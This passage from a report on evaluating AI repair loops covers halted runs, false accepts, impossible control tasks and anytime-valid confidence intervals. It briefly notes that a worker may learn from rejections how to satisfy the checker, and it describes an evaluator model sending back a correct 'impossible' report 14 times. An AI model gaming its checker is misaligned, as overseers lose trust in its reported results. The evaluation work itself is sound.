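The 40 halted runs used three attempts each, or 120 of the 205 total. Leaving them out would make the loop look much better, because the 60 passed runs averaged 1.4 attempts and 90% of their repairs were correct. Someone deciding whether to use the loop on a new task needs to know that it produced 54 correct repairs in 100 runs, and what all 205 attempts cost.

A run may also halt through no fault of the worker, because the checker rejected a good repair, the limit was too low, or the task was impossible. In *Knowing When to Stop*, an article for the investment firm a16z, Yoko Li (2026) describes a test with an impossible task. Claude Code had to raise a web page's Lighthouse score to 100, but an artificial delay on the server capped the score at about 89. The first $1.40 raised the score from 26 to 89, and the remaining $2.84, or 67% of the total, brought no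 improvement. Around the fifth try, the worker correctly reported that the goal was impossible, but the evaluator model sent it back 14 times anyway. A limit on attempts without progress could have ended the run much sooner. This single trial does not show how often evaluators make this mistake.

An auditor should therefore examine a sample of halted runs with the same stricter check used for the passes. If 4 of the 40 contained a correct repair that the checker had rejected, the worker would have solved at least 58 tasks, though the loop would still have delivered only 54. The 58 is relevant to choosing a model, and the 54 to deciding whether to use the loop.

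Halting can also be the right result. A team can include a few tasks it knows are impossible, where the loop should halt or report that it is blocked. Any pass on such a task is a false accept, which the team can identify without further review. Runs that an operator stopped or that ended in a harness error should be counted separately. If there are many, the report should give the success rate both with and without them, since errors may be more common on long or difficult tasks.

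### Looking repeatedly at growing data

The 100 runs were a fixed set, but a working loop adds to its log every day. Checking the results after each batch and stopping as soon as they look convincing makes chance findings more likely. If the feedback has no effect and the team tests for a difference at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the probability of at least one "significant" result is about 19%.

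The simplest remedy is to decide on the number of runs beforehand and analyse them once. A team that wants to watch the results continuously can use an anytime-valid confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to stay reliable however often the team checks the results and whenever it stops. These intervals are less precise. On one set of Bhardwaj and colleagues' data, an ordinary upper limit on the false-accept rate was 6.6%, while the anytime-valid limit was 19.2%.

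Such an interval estimates the average false-accept rate of the attempts already in the log and does not predict the rate for later attempts. In the researchers' simulations, nominal 95% intervals always contained the average for the recorded attempts, but the same intervals, when computed from a single loop, contained the rate for loops in general only 83% of the time. The guarantee can also fail if a worker learns from rejections how to satisfy the checker, because the calculation assumes an upper limit on each attempt's error rate.

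A change to the model, the prompt or the checker should start a new series. If the team replaces the model after run 60, an average over all 100 runs describes neither version. An auditor can use the versions and digests in the records to find where the change happened and analyse the runs on each side separately.
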